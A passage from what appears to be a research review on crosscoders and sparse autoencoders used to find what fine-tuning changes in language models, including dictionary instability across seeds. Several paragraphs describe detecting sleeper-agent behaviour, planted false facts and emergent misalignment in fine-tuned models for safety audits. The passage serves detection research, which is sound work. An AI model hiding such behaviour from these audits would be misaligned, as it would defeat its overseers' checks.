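Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of inputs. This rule doesn't directly reward shortening a direction, so weak base directions can remain. A decoupled pair also takes up two of the limited places, while a shared latent would take one. The new crosscoder found fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed both tests. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in each crosscoder, more of the BatchTopK latents passed at every cutoff tested.

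### What the surviving latents represent and do

Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents have clear meanings that suit a chat model. One is active when the user states something false, and another responds to the length of answer the user requests. A third represents questions about the model's own experiences. It reached a strength of 57 when a user asked the model when it had been scared, but only 16 when the question was about people in general. Several are involved in refusals and have different triggers. One for stereotypes was strongly active on a remark about disliking French people but inactive on a request for instructions to build a bomb.

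To test whether these latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. On tokens 2 to 10 of the answers, adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents reduced the divergence by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by only 6%. In the first crosscoder, latents with high relative norms were no better at reducing the divergence than those with lower ones.

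Even adding all the dictionary's latents reduced the divergence by only 78% on the early tokens and 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct had slightly more effect than the part it reconstructed. A list of chat-only latents may therefore describe how a chat model begins an answer much better than how it continues.

Much of the effect also depends on a few positions in the text. About 40% of the chat-only latents were mostly active on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Using the chat model's activations at these markers, and the base model's everywhere else, worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. New features could plausibly form at these markers, because fine-tuning gives them a function they seldom have in pretraining text. But the base model's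 existing features could also have become active there.

### Reserving room for rare features

BatchTopK may make the opposite error, missing features that are specific to one model. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model. Its total benefit is 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over a chat-only latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 in one model. When they chose latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number that passed the tests did not increase.

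The crosscoder with the penalty has a similar bias. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated contexts. They reproduced this in a simulation with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but the difference disappeared when they used 4,096 latents for 450 features. When there are too few latents, a model-specific latent has to represent several things to be worth including. This would explain why Lindsey and colleagues couldn't interpret most of the model-specific latents they found.

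Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by making about 10,000 of 250,000 latents permanently shared and giving them a smaller penalty. The shared latents captured much of what the models had in common. In a comparison of a sleeper agent with the model it came from, most of the remaining model-specific latents had a single clear meaning, and about 90% were related to the sleeper behaviour.

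Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, went further and reserved part of the dictionary for each model. A latent in model A's part can't contribute to model B's reconstruction. In a simulation with 2,048 known features, 102 of them specific to one model or the other, this design recovered more of those 102 than earlier designs did, especially when the dictionary was small. It also usually produced more false positives, including shared features placed in one model's part. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because missing a dangerous feature is worse for a safety audit than checking a harmless one.

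In this design, a missing direction is no longer evidence that a feature is specific to one model, because the researchers set that direction to zero themselves. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested specificity separately, by training a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and using it to translate a latent's direction. They added the original and translated directions to their respective models, and Claude judged how similar the resulting answers were. Latents from the reserved parts were more likely to have no equivalent effect in the other model. But the models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, which different companies trained. A base model and its chat version have far more in common, so the advantage may not hold for fine-tuning.

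### Narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning teaches a model one fact or habit, and the change may be too small and too rare to earn a place in an ordinary crosscoder. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the loss for the difference between the two activations:

extra loss = ‖(x_tuned − x_base) − Σ hᵢ(cᵢ − bᵢ)‖²

Here cᵢ is the latent's direction in the fine-tuned model. The sum includes only the 80% of latents that Kassem and colleagues reserved for differences between the models, so the shared latents can't account for the change. They also had both models answer many general prompts, then ran each answer through both models. The answers differ in ways that reflect the fine-tuning, which makes a weak change easier to detect.

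They tested the method on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned for studies of this kind. Two had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. Another had learned to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it, and a fourth had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Training the other six on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice had made them behave badly on unrelated subjects too.

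For each model, Kassem and colleagues examined the three latents with the highest relative norms. They counted a success if at least one had the expected meaning and changed the relevant behaviour when they added or subtracted its direction. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the method with permanently shared latents succeeded on six. The paper reports four successes for ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, although it lists five for one version. As a control, they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every relative norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method doesn't show differences when there are none.

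These results show that a crosscoder can find the effect of a small change. It is less clear whether the change involves a new feature, because the directions often worked in the original model too. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed once Kassem and colleagues added the cake latent's direction. Adding the main direction from the models trained on bad advice also made their original models behave badly. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the original model already had this capability but did not normally use it.

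The conclusion goes a little too far. The experiment shows that the original model's later layers respond to the direction, but the model may never have produced that direction on ordinary text. Ward and colleagues found the reverse with backtracking, where the base model produced a direction but did not backtrack in response to it. If fine-tuning merely reuses a feature, the original model should both produce it somewhere and respond to it in a similar way. The cat latent did worse even on the second requirement, since its direction made the original model talk about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, with no particular preference for cats.

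### Language models that learn to use images

A language model trained only on text has never received an image, so teaching it to use images is a good place to look for new features. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, studied LLaVA-More, which converts an image encoder's output into vectors that the language model Llama 3.1 8B processes like tokens. Fine-tuning teaches the system to answer questions about pictures.

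Naghashyar and colleagues used Bricken and colleagues' approach, continuing to train published SAEs for the language model on activations from 50,000 pairs of images and questions. After training only on the question's word positions, the SAEs left an average of 0.5% of the variance unexplained, and their directions stayed close to the original ones. After training on image positions, they left 3.7% unexplained, and their directions in the early layers turned far from the original ones.

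This contrast suggests that the old features still describe how the model represents words, even when the words are about a picture. The old dictionary fits image positions less well, at least in early layers. But the vectors at those positions come from outside the language model, so a poor fit doesn't show that fine-tuning created new features inside it. For the rest of the study, Naghashyar and colleagues used only the dictionaries trained on word positions, because these were more stable. This meant they did not search the image positions, where new features were most likely.

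They selected latents that were active during questions about images and whose directions were among the 25% that had rotated most. About 5% of all latents met both conditions. This figure is weak evidence of how much fine-tuning changed, because some latents would be in the most-rotated 25% even after very gentle fine-tuning. They then looked for latents that were more active on questions about position, such as what was behind or to the left of an object. To rule out responses to particular words, they replaced the questions with general requests to describe where objects were, and kept only the latents that were still active.

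Removing one of these directions often damaged the matching ability. For the six latents with the largest effects, accuracy fell by 8 to 16 percentage points on questions about the corresponding relation and by less than 1 point on general questions about images. Removing random latents changed accuracy by less than 2 points. Naghashyar and colleagues drew the test questions from those that activated each latent most, which probably made the drops larger. Even so, the model clearly uses these directions to answer questions about position.

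It is less clear that the features are new. The language model was trained on many sentences about things being above or beside other things, so it very probably had features for these relations before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have connected images to those features and rotated their directions somewhat. Researchers could test this by removing the original directions from the original language model and giving it spatial questions in plain text. If it became worse at answering them, the multimodal model would probably be using old features with a new source of input.

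### When an old feature looks new

If a chat-only latent passes the tests of Minder and colleagues, then on the tokens where the latent is active, the chat model's activation contains its direction and the base model's activation contains little of it. The tests give no weight to tokens where the latent is inactive, so the base model may use the same direction on other text.

Suppose the base model has a feature for apologies that is active when characters in stories say sorry. After fine-tuning, it is also active when the chat model declines a dangerous request. This is feature drift, since the direction has not changed. Minder and colleagues say a crosscoder should ideally give such a feature a shared latent for the contexts where both models use it, and a chat-only latent for the contexts where only the chat model does. A chat-only latent can therefore be accurate and still represent an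 old feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations.

Drift may also explain an odd result from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who found almost equal numbers of latents specific to the original and fine-tuned models. The latents they could interpret also had similar subjects. When they simulated two models that had the same features but often used them at different times, the crosscoder represented these features as specific to one model or the other, in equal numbers. They consider this at least a partial explanation, though the open-source replication on Gemma 2 did not find the same symmetry.

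New combinations of old features cause a similar problem. Let "dangerous request" lie along (1,0) and "apology" along (0,1). On a dangerous request, the base model's activation is (2,0), and the chat model's is (2,2) because it has learned to apologise. A crosscoder can represent this with a shared latent along (1,0) and a chat-only latent along (0,1), which looks like an added feature. It can also use one shared latent whose direction is (1,0) in the base model and (1,1) in the chat model, which looks like a 45-degree rotation. Both versions reconstruct the activations exactly, and the chat model still has both of the base model's features. The single latent has a lower penalty (about 4.8 instead of 6, before multiplying by λ) and uses one dictionary entry instead of two. But the crosscoder also needs a latent for apologies in other contexts, so which version it learns depends on the rest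 of the data and the size of the dictionary.

Researchers can narrow the possibilities by comparing a chat-only latent's direction with the directions in a dictionary made for the base model. A close match with one old latent suggests drift, and a good match with a sum of two or three suggests a new combination. A direction that takes many old latents to rebuild is a better candidate for a new feature. The number matters because a dictionary with more latents than dimensions can usually rebuild any direction if it uses enough of them. The result also determines how to repair an old interpretability map. Researchers can relabel an existing latent if the feature has drifted, but they need to add a latent for a new direction.

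## The view that there is no single decomposition to preserve

The main argument for the third view is that a dictionary depends on the tool that produced it as well as on the network, so a changed dictionary need not mean a changed network. When researchers train a second dictionary on the same unchanged model, many of its latents differ from those in the first. This casts doubt on comparisons between a chat-only latent and a dictionary made for the base model, because they assume that the dictionary lists the base model's features correctly.

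### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same model, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the seed. Latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. They matched latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A in one SAE has cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with latents C and D in another, and latent B in the first SAE has similarities of 0.85 and 0.1 with them. Pairing A with its closest match, C, leaves B with D, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A with D and B with C, for a total of 1.65.

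They matched the latents once by the decoder's directions and once by the encoder's, which determine when each latent is active. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Only about 30% of latents were shared for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on one component of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

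Some of the unmatched latents have clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict its activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 and was active on characters inside longer words. An easily understood latent can therefore be missing from another SAE of the same model.

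Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's loss function, which has many local minima, so different starting weights can lead to different solutions. Earlier research had found much more agreement. Braun and colleagues, for example, reported that their SAEs for GPT-2 were robust to a change of seed. But the earlier SAEs were smaller and used ReLU with a sparsity penalty, a design that Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable than TopK.

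### How size and training data change the latents

The overlap between seeds also fell when Paulo and Belrose added more latents to the dictionary. One reason to expect different latents at different sizes is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. For example, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger SAE had separate latents for the letters, the digits and the encoded text.

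Another reason is feature absorption, which leaves gaps in broad latents such as the one for "starts with S". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined one such gap in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where this latent did not fire on the word "short". The direction of a separate latent for "short" included part of the "starts with S" direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After they removed the shared part from its direction, setting the latent to zero had no significant effect.

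The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and both have strength 1 on "short". With a separate latent for each, the strengths add up to 2. One latent pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a strength of about 1.41. Whether the SAE has a latent for "short" depends on the size of its dictionary and probably on how often the word occurs in its training text. Two dictionaries for the same model could therefore have different gaps if one was trained on conversations and the other on web pages.

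Absorption doesn't seem to be the main reason why different seeds produce different dictionaries. An early post about this research by EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, suggested it might be, because different absorptions can lead to similar losses. Paulo and Belrose argue against this in their later paper, since longer training increases absorption but made their dictionaries more alike.

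In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B and used Paulo and Belrose's matching test to compare each with an SAE trained on 500 million. For one BatchTopK design, 2% of the latents matched at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU design, the figures were 28%, 41% and 47%. Yet even the SAEs trained on 5 million activations were only modestly worse at preserving the language model's predictions, so similar reconstruction scores are poor evidence that two SAEs contain the same latents.

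Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be an unlikely coincidence unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, sharing a seed doesn't guarantee similar latents either.

The choice of activations matters as well as their number. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen to be as varied as possible. For Gemma, the activation vectors in the varied samples were 19–29% longer on average. The varied samples led to worse reconstruction but usually to latents that were easier to describe.

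### The argument against canonical units

SAEs of different sizes give different lists of features, and Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no size gives the right one. They define a canonical set of units as unique (it has no equally good alternative), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones).

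One test of whether an SAE finds a complete set of features added latents from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768. Of the larger SAE's latents, 657 had no close match in the smaller one, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". Adding these latents usually improved reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Adding the rest usually made reconstruction worse, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice.

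To test atomicity, Leask and colleagues took an SAE with 49,152 latents and trained another SAE on its directions, treating each direction as if it were an activation. This meta-SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts related to science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Larger dictionaries are therefore more complete, because they contain new information, but less atomic, because they also contain new combinations of old units.

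The evidence against atomicity is the weaker half of the argument. The parts the meta-SAE found explain only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. A network might also use "Einstein" as one unit even if its direction overlaps with those for science and Germany. Leask and colleagues are themselves unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

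SAEs could also fail to find a correct list of features that does exist. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using artificial data they had built from 100 features in 32 dimensions, so the correct list was known. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. With so many features in one plane, different sets of directions can reconstruct the data about equally well.

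Mathematicians have proved that SAEs can recover the true features under some conditions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites one such proof, which requires very few features to be active at once and restricts the angles between their directions. Ghosh and colleagues proved that a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the data will approach one trained on all of it as the dataset grows. But they had to assume that the best dictionary is unique and that training finds it, and both points are in dispute.

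Nobody has the true list of features for a real language model, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes testing whether independent training runs give approximately the same dictionary. If they don't, most of the dictionaries must be wrong about the true features, assuming there are any. Agreement isn't enough to show that the dictionaries are right, because every run could absorb "starts with S" in the same way.

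### Controls for comparing two models

Suppose researchers train one SAE on a base model and another on its chat model, and the two share 30% of their latents. If two SAEs trained on the unchanged base model with different seeds also share 30%, the overlap shows nothing about fine-tuning. If they share 60%, the extra mismatch between the base and chat SAEs is evidence that something other than the seed has changed. That could still be the text used to train the SAEs, so all of them need the same training text, dictionary size and sparsity.

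The control also has to treat seeds the same way as the comparison between base and chat SAEs. If those SAEs start from different seeds, the two base SAEs in the control should as well. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same seed. They think this explains at least part of the agreement that another group found between dictionaries for neighbouring layers. Ideally, researchers would train several controls to see how much the overlap varies by chance.

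Researchers can avoid retraining by freezing the old dictionary, as Galichin and colleagues did in their transfer experiments. Any change in its readings must then come from the network or the text. A crosscoder avoids the matching problem, but training one from another seed might produce a different list of chat-only latents. The safest candidates are the latents that reappear when researchers repeat the training.

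Most of the evidence for the first two views comes from frozen or jointly trained dictionaries, so disagreement between seeds doesn't refute that evidence, but it makes counts of latents less meaningful. For example, Lindsey and colleagues counted model-specific latents in one crosscoder, and another crosscoder could give a different number even if it reconstructed both models equally well.

### What separate dictionaries have in common

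The low overlap figures understate how much separate dictionaries agree about the most important parts of the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Agreement was higher than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments partly because the dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions.

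Removing stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stable latents were more often described in terms of phrases or broader meanings, and unstable ones in terms of word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, stable latents became rare, so the stability reflects structure learned in training. The unstable latents were less arbitrary than they looked, because they lay in much the same lower-dimensional region of activation space in every run.

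With more training, the share of unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents, but at a similar sparsity they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs. When checking an old interpretability map after fine-tuning, it makes sense to start with the stable latents. The unstable ones are less important on average, but they aren't safe to ignore, because a rare latent may matter only in a few dangerous situations.

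Related models can also share features even if their activations use different coordinates. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted a linear map with an offset from one model's activations to those of a larger model in the same family. The smaller model processes the text up to some layer, the map translates its activations, and the later layers of the larger model finish the computation. Stitching GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. Stitching two Gemma 2 models gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone.

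The maps also transferred interpretability tools between models. A linear probe trained on one small Pythia model was about as accurate on a larger one as a probe trained on the larger model itself. SAEs transferred less well, but starting a new SAE from a transferred one reduced the computation needed to reach a high explained variance by roughly 30–50%. Features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred more consistently than features for meaning.

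Chen and colleagues didn't test base and chat models, but a similar map could perhaps correct an old dictionary if fine-tuning had rotated many directions in the same way. However, a map between two activation spaces can translate either of two conflicting dictionaries, so successful stitching shows that the models share a space but isn't evidence for a canonical way to divide it into units.

Researchers can test a latent's causal effect without a canonical list by removing its contribution and measuring how the output changes. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) used this method in image networks to compare latents matched between SAEs with different seeds, removing each latent separately. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects was at most 25% of the squared size of the first latent's effect. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70%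 of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random directions.

Li could predict most of these results without running the later layers, by comparing what the two latents added to the activations:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity between the two directions, ρ is the cosine similarity between the latents' strengths across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions are very similar (c = 0.95) but the latents are often active on different tokens (ρ = 0.5), the error is 1.05 when r = 1. Li predicted a pass when the error was at most 0.25, and was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. By this measure the usual matching threshold of 0.7 is very loose, because two latents whose directions have that cosine similarity can't have an error below 0.51, even if they are always active together.

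A similar test would work on an old map after fine-tuning. Researchers could remove a latent's contribution from both the base model and the chat model on the same text, then compare how the outputs change. If the changes are nearly the same, the old latent still predicts the intervention's effect, even if a newly trained dictionary would not contain it.

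## Does accurate reconstruction mean the old labels still apply?

A frozen SAE could reconstruct a fine-tuned model's activations as well as before while using different latents. Because a label describes when a latent is active, some labels could then be wrong even though the reconstruction score hadn't dropped. The three views have different implications for the labels. If fine-tuning reuses existing features, latents may become active in new situations but should keep their meanings. If it adds features, some old latents should start responding to content that their labels don't mention. If there was never a single correct dictionary, many labels should turn out to be inaccurate even in the original model when researchers change the text.

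### Similar activations, different latents

Chopra directly compared the activations and latents of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, before and after fine-tuning on four tasks: logical inference (the MultiNLI dataset), school maths, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. Chopra used the SAEs Google had published for the original model and kept them frozen. They covered layers 7, 13 and 22 (out of 26), each in three sizes from about 16,000 to 262,000 latents. Chopra ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same test texts and calculated two cosine similarities per token, one between the activations and one between the lists of latent strengths. The table gives the averages at layer 22 for the largest SAE, at the end of fine-tuning.

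| Task | Training examples | Similarity of activations | Similarity of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School maths | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusals | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The latents changed far more than the activations on every task. For logical inference, the latents' similarity had already fallen to 0.740 after 400 examples. The gap was smaller at layer 7, where the final similarities for the same task were 0.996 for activations and 0.874 for latents.

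Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.96 can still differ substantially. If both have length L, the distance between them is L√(2(1 − cos)), which at 0.96 is 0.28L. A change of 28% is enough to switch weak latents on or off, because these SAEs set a latent's strength to zero when its reading falls below that latent's threshold.

Suppose ten latents have perpendicular directions and a threshold of 1. In the original model, five have readings of 1.1 and five have readings of 0.9. Fine-tuning swaps the two groups. Every reading changes by only 0.2, and the activations before and after fine-tuning have a cosine similarity of 9.9 / 10.1, or 0.98. But the two models have no active latents in common, so the similarity of their latents is 0. In both models, the SAE omits the five weaker readings, which gives a squared error of 4.05 out of 10.1, so the reconstruction score stays the same even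 though a completely different set of latents is active.

The two similarities can also differ because the SAE subtracts a fixed offset from each activation before computing the latents, while the raw similarity includes that offset. The latents therefore describe only what remains after the subtraction. If the offset makes up 90% of the squared length and is perpendicular to the rest, a raw similarity of 0.96 means a similarity of only 0.6 between the remaining parts. Chopra doesn't report the size of the offset, but a large one could explain most of the gap even if thresholds had no effect.

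Chopra concludes that there is "significant underlying semantic drift" despite the stable activations. The drop in similarity is too large to come from only a few weakly active latents turning on or off. If some latents kept their strengths and others entirely replaced the rest, a similarity of 0.557 would mean that the replaced latents carried about 44% of the squared strength. This does not by itself show a change of meaning, and the study is small. It covers one model with a billion parameters, with 100 test examples for three of the tasks and 13 for tool calls.

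It also lacks a control in which the activations change randomly by the same amount. Spread evenly over the model's 1,152 dimensions, a change of 28% would typically move the reading along any one direction by about 0.8% of the activation's length. That is small, but in a dictionary of 262,144 latents, about eight would rise by more than four times that much by chance. If random changes also lowered the similarity of the latents to around 0.56, the result would reflect the SAE more than fine-tuning. Chopra shifted activations along the main directions of change and counted the latents that switched on or off, but compared these directions only with one another.

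The active latents can also change without any change to the model. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) finds that some latents active on a short prompt containing a noun are no longer active after an adjective is added. A comparison between two models therefore needs a baseline for how much the active latents change within one model.

Chopra also draws conclusions from the labels of latents without checking whether the labels still fitted after fine-tuning. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website with automatically written descriptions of latents, and a language model sorted those of the most disrupted latents into seven categories. After fine-tuning on logical inference, four of the ten disrupted latents at layer 22 fell under "code". Chopra infers that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features, since the task involves no programming. But ten latents is a small sample, and a latent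 labelled "code" may have responded to any rigidly structured text all along, or may have begun to do so after fine-tuning. The share of disrupted latents with apparently irrelevant labels also varied with the size of the SAE. For tool calls, it was 42.5% with the smallest SAE and 12.0% with the largest.

### Measuring reconstruction and turnover together

Chopra doesn't report reconstruction errors, so we can't tell from these results whether accurate reconstruction and a high turnover of latents occur together. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. They took CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and fine-tuned its image half to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They applied an SAE made for the original model to every version and calculated the overlap between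 active latents the same way Galichin and colleagues calculated their intersection ratio.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet accuracy | FVU of the old SAE | Overlap with original latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| With a penalty on changes to activations | 82.8% | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| With a penalty on newly active latents | 82.9% | 0.25 | 0.78 |

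After ordinary fine-tuning, the old dictionary reconstructed activations so poorly that its FVU rose above 1. With a penalty on changes to the activations, the FVU hardly changed, but the overlap in active latents fell to 0.67, which means about three of the 16 latents active for each image were different. Morelli and colleagues also combined a penalty on newly active latents with one on changes that the SAE's directions can't express. This gave slightly worse reconstruction but more overlap, so choosing between these last two models by FVU would favor the one whose latents had changed more.

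This also suggests that developers could fine-tune a model in a way that preserves its interpretability map without losing accuracy. The higher overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because training rewarded it directly. A latent could stay active on the same images but start to affect the classification differently.

Reinforcement learning can produce the same pattern in a language model. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 chat model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems and saved 13 versions during training. They then trained one SAE on activations from all the versions together. Between the first version and the last, the FVU rose only from 0.521 to 0.539, while the overlap of active latents fell to 0.716, or about 27 of 32 in common. Because the SAE was also trained on the later versions, this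 isn't a test of an old map. It does show that the FVU can stay almost level while the active latents change, although an SAE that leaves more than half the variance unexplained can measure such changes only crudely.

Reconstruction error can also be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction errors and fewer active latents than SAEs for base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text.

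### Pruned models

Pruning shrinks a model by setting many of its weights to zero. It is a useful comparison for fine-tuning because it changes the weights without teaching the model anything. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied Google's SAEs to pruned versions of two Gemma models. They removed weights either by size alone or with Wanda, which also factors in the typical size of each weight's inputs.

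After Wanda removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, the old SAE still reconstructed 97.6% of the variance, with FVU rising from 0.011 to 0.024. Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who use Wanda to prune up to half the weights can keep using existing SAEs. But this pruning made the model useless, raising its perplexity on ordinary text from 64 to 34,020. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 64 corresponds to a choice between 64 equally likely tokens.

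The SAE covers only one middle layer, so some of the damage may be in later layers. The score probably also overstates how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. An FVU of 0.011 from about 11 active latents suggests that a few very large coordinates account for most of the variance. Borobia and colleagues rescaled every coordinate to the same variance before training their own SAEs on the same unpruned model, and got an FVU of 0.367 with 64 active latents. The result was less extreme on Gemma 2 2B, where the old SAE's FVU rose from 0.267 to 0.373 after Wanda removed half the weights, and to 0.533 after pruning by size.

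Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, compared old SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned model. In the residual stream of a half-pruned Gemma 2 2B, the old SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one 88.3%. They also tested whether changing latents could alter one fact about a person or place without altering others. The old SAE did better on the birth countries of Nobel prize winners (0.79 against 0.63) and worse on the countries of cities (0.58 against 0.64). These results are better evidence than reconstruction alone that the old directions still have distinct effects, but they are little evidence that the old labels still apply, because such tests find the latents that matter to each concept without using their written descriptions.

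Matching directions don't remove the need to check labels either. Borobia and colleagues trained new SAEs on pruned models and looked for latents whose directions matched those in an SAE for the original. After pruning by size had removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of latents had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most frequently active fifth. They suggest that pruning spares specialised features. But both SAEs probably started from the same random seed, and rare latents receive few updates in training, so these latents may match because they stayed close to the same starting weights. SAEs with different seeds shared fewer than 4% of their latents.

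Borobia and colleagues also removed latents one at a time and found that the well-matched and poorly matched ones affected the output almost equally. They conclude that a latent's survival doesn't predict its importance. But they measured each effect by replacing the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, minus one latent, and comparing the output with the model's original output. The result therefore includes the SAE's entire reconstruction error, which is the same for every latent and could easily hide the effect of removing one.

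### Evidence about labels and effects after fine-tuning

Few studies retest old labels on a fine-tuned model. Most assume that the labels carry over, as Zhang and colleagues did when they tracked one dictionary through maths training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) keeps a base model's SAE fixed and explicitly assumes that its latents are "in some sense 'meaningful'" for the fine-tuned models. The researchers then tested selected latents by intervening on them, which is a sound way to check a few latents that matter for a particular behaviour but leaves the rest of the dictionary unchecked.

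*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) comes closer to testing labels. The researchers used LoRA to adapt a language model to maths problems alongside an SAE, and varied the strength of a penalty that pushed the latents' directions apart. For each resulting SAE, a language model described 2,000 latents, then picked the text that matched each description from five candidates. It was right 37–47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Each latent that the paper discusses also kept its index at every penalty strength, which the researchers take as evidence against unintended changes of meaning. But the language model wrote the descriptions after fine-tuning, so its scores show that the latents still had describable meanings but not whether those meanings had changed.

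Du and colleagues have the most detailed results on causal effects. The latents that reinforcement learning strengthened were mostly active on arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. Adding these latents' directions to the original model raised the share of answers that were correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. Most of the gain came from formatting, as one would expect from the labels. The share with the right answer in any format rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%.

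Another group of latents seemed to be involved in the arithmetic itself. Removing them from the trained model cut its accuracy on school maths problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting latents made almost no difference. But setting the arithmetic latents to a high strength in the original model raised accuracy by only 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 for reinforcement learning. A trained model can therefore depend on latents that don't produce the same ability in the original. Du and colleagues report removing the latents only from trained models, so it isn't clear whether training changed what these latents do or only how long they stay active.

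### How researchers could settle the question

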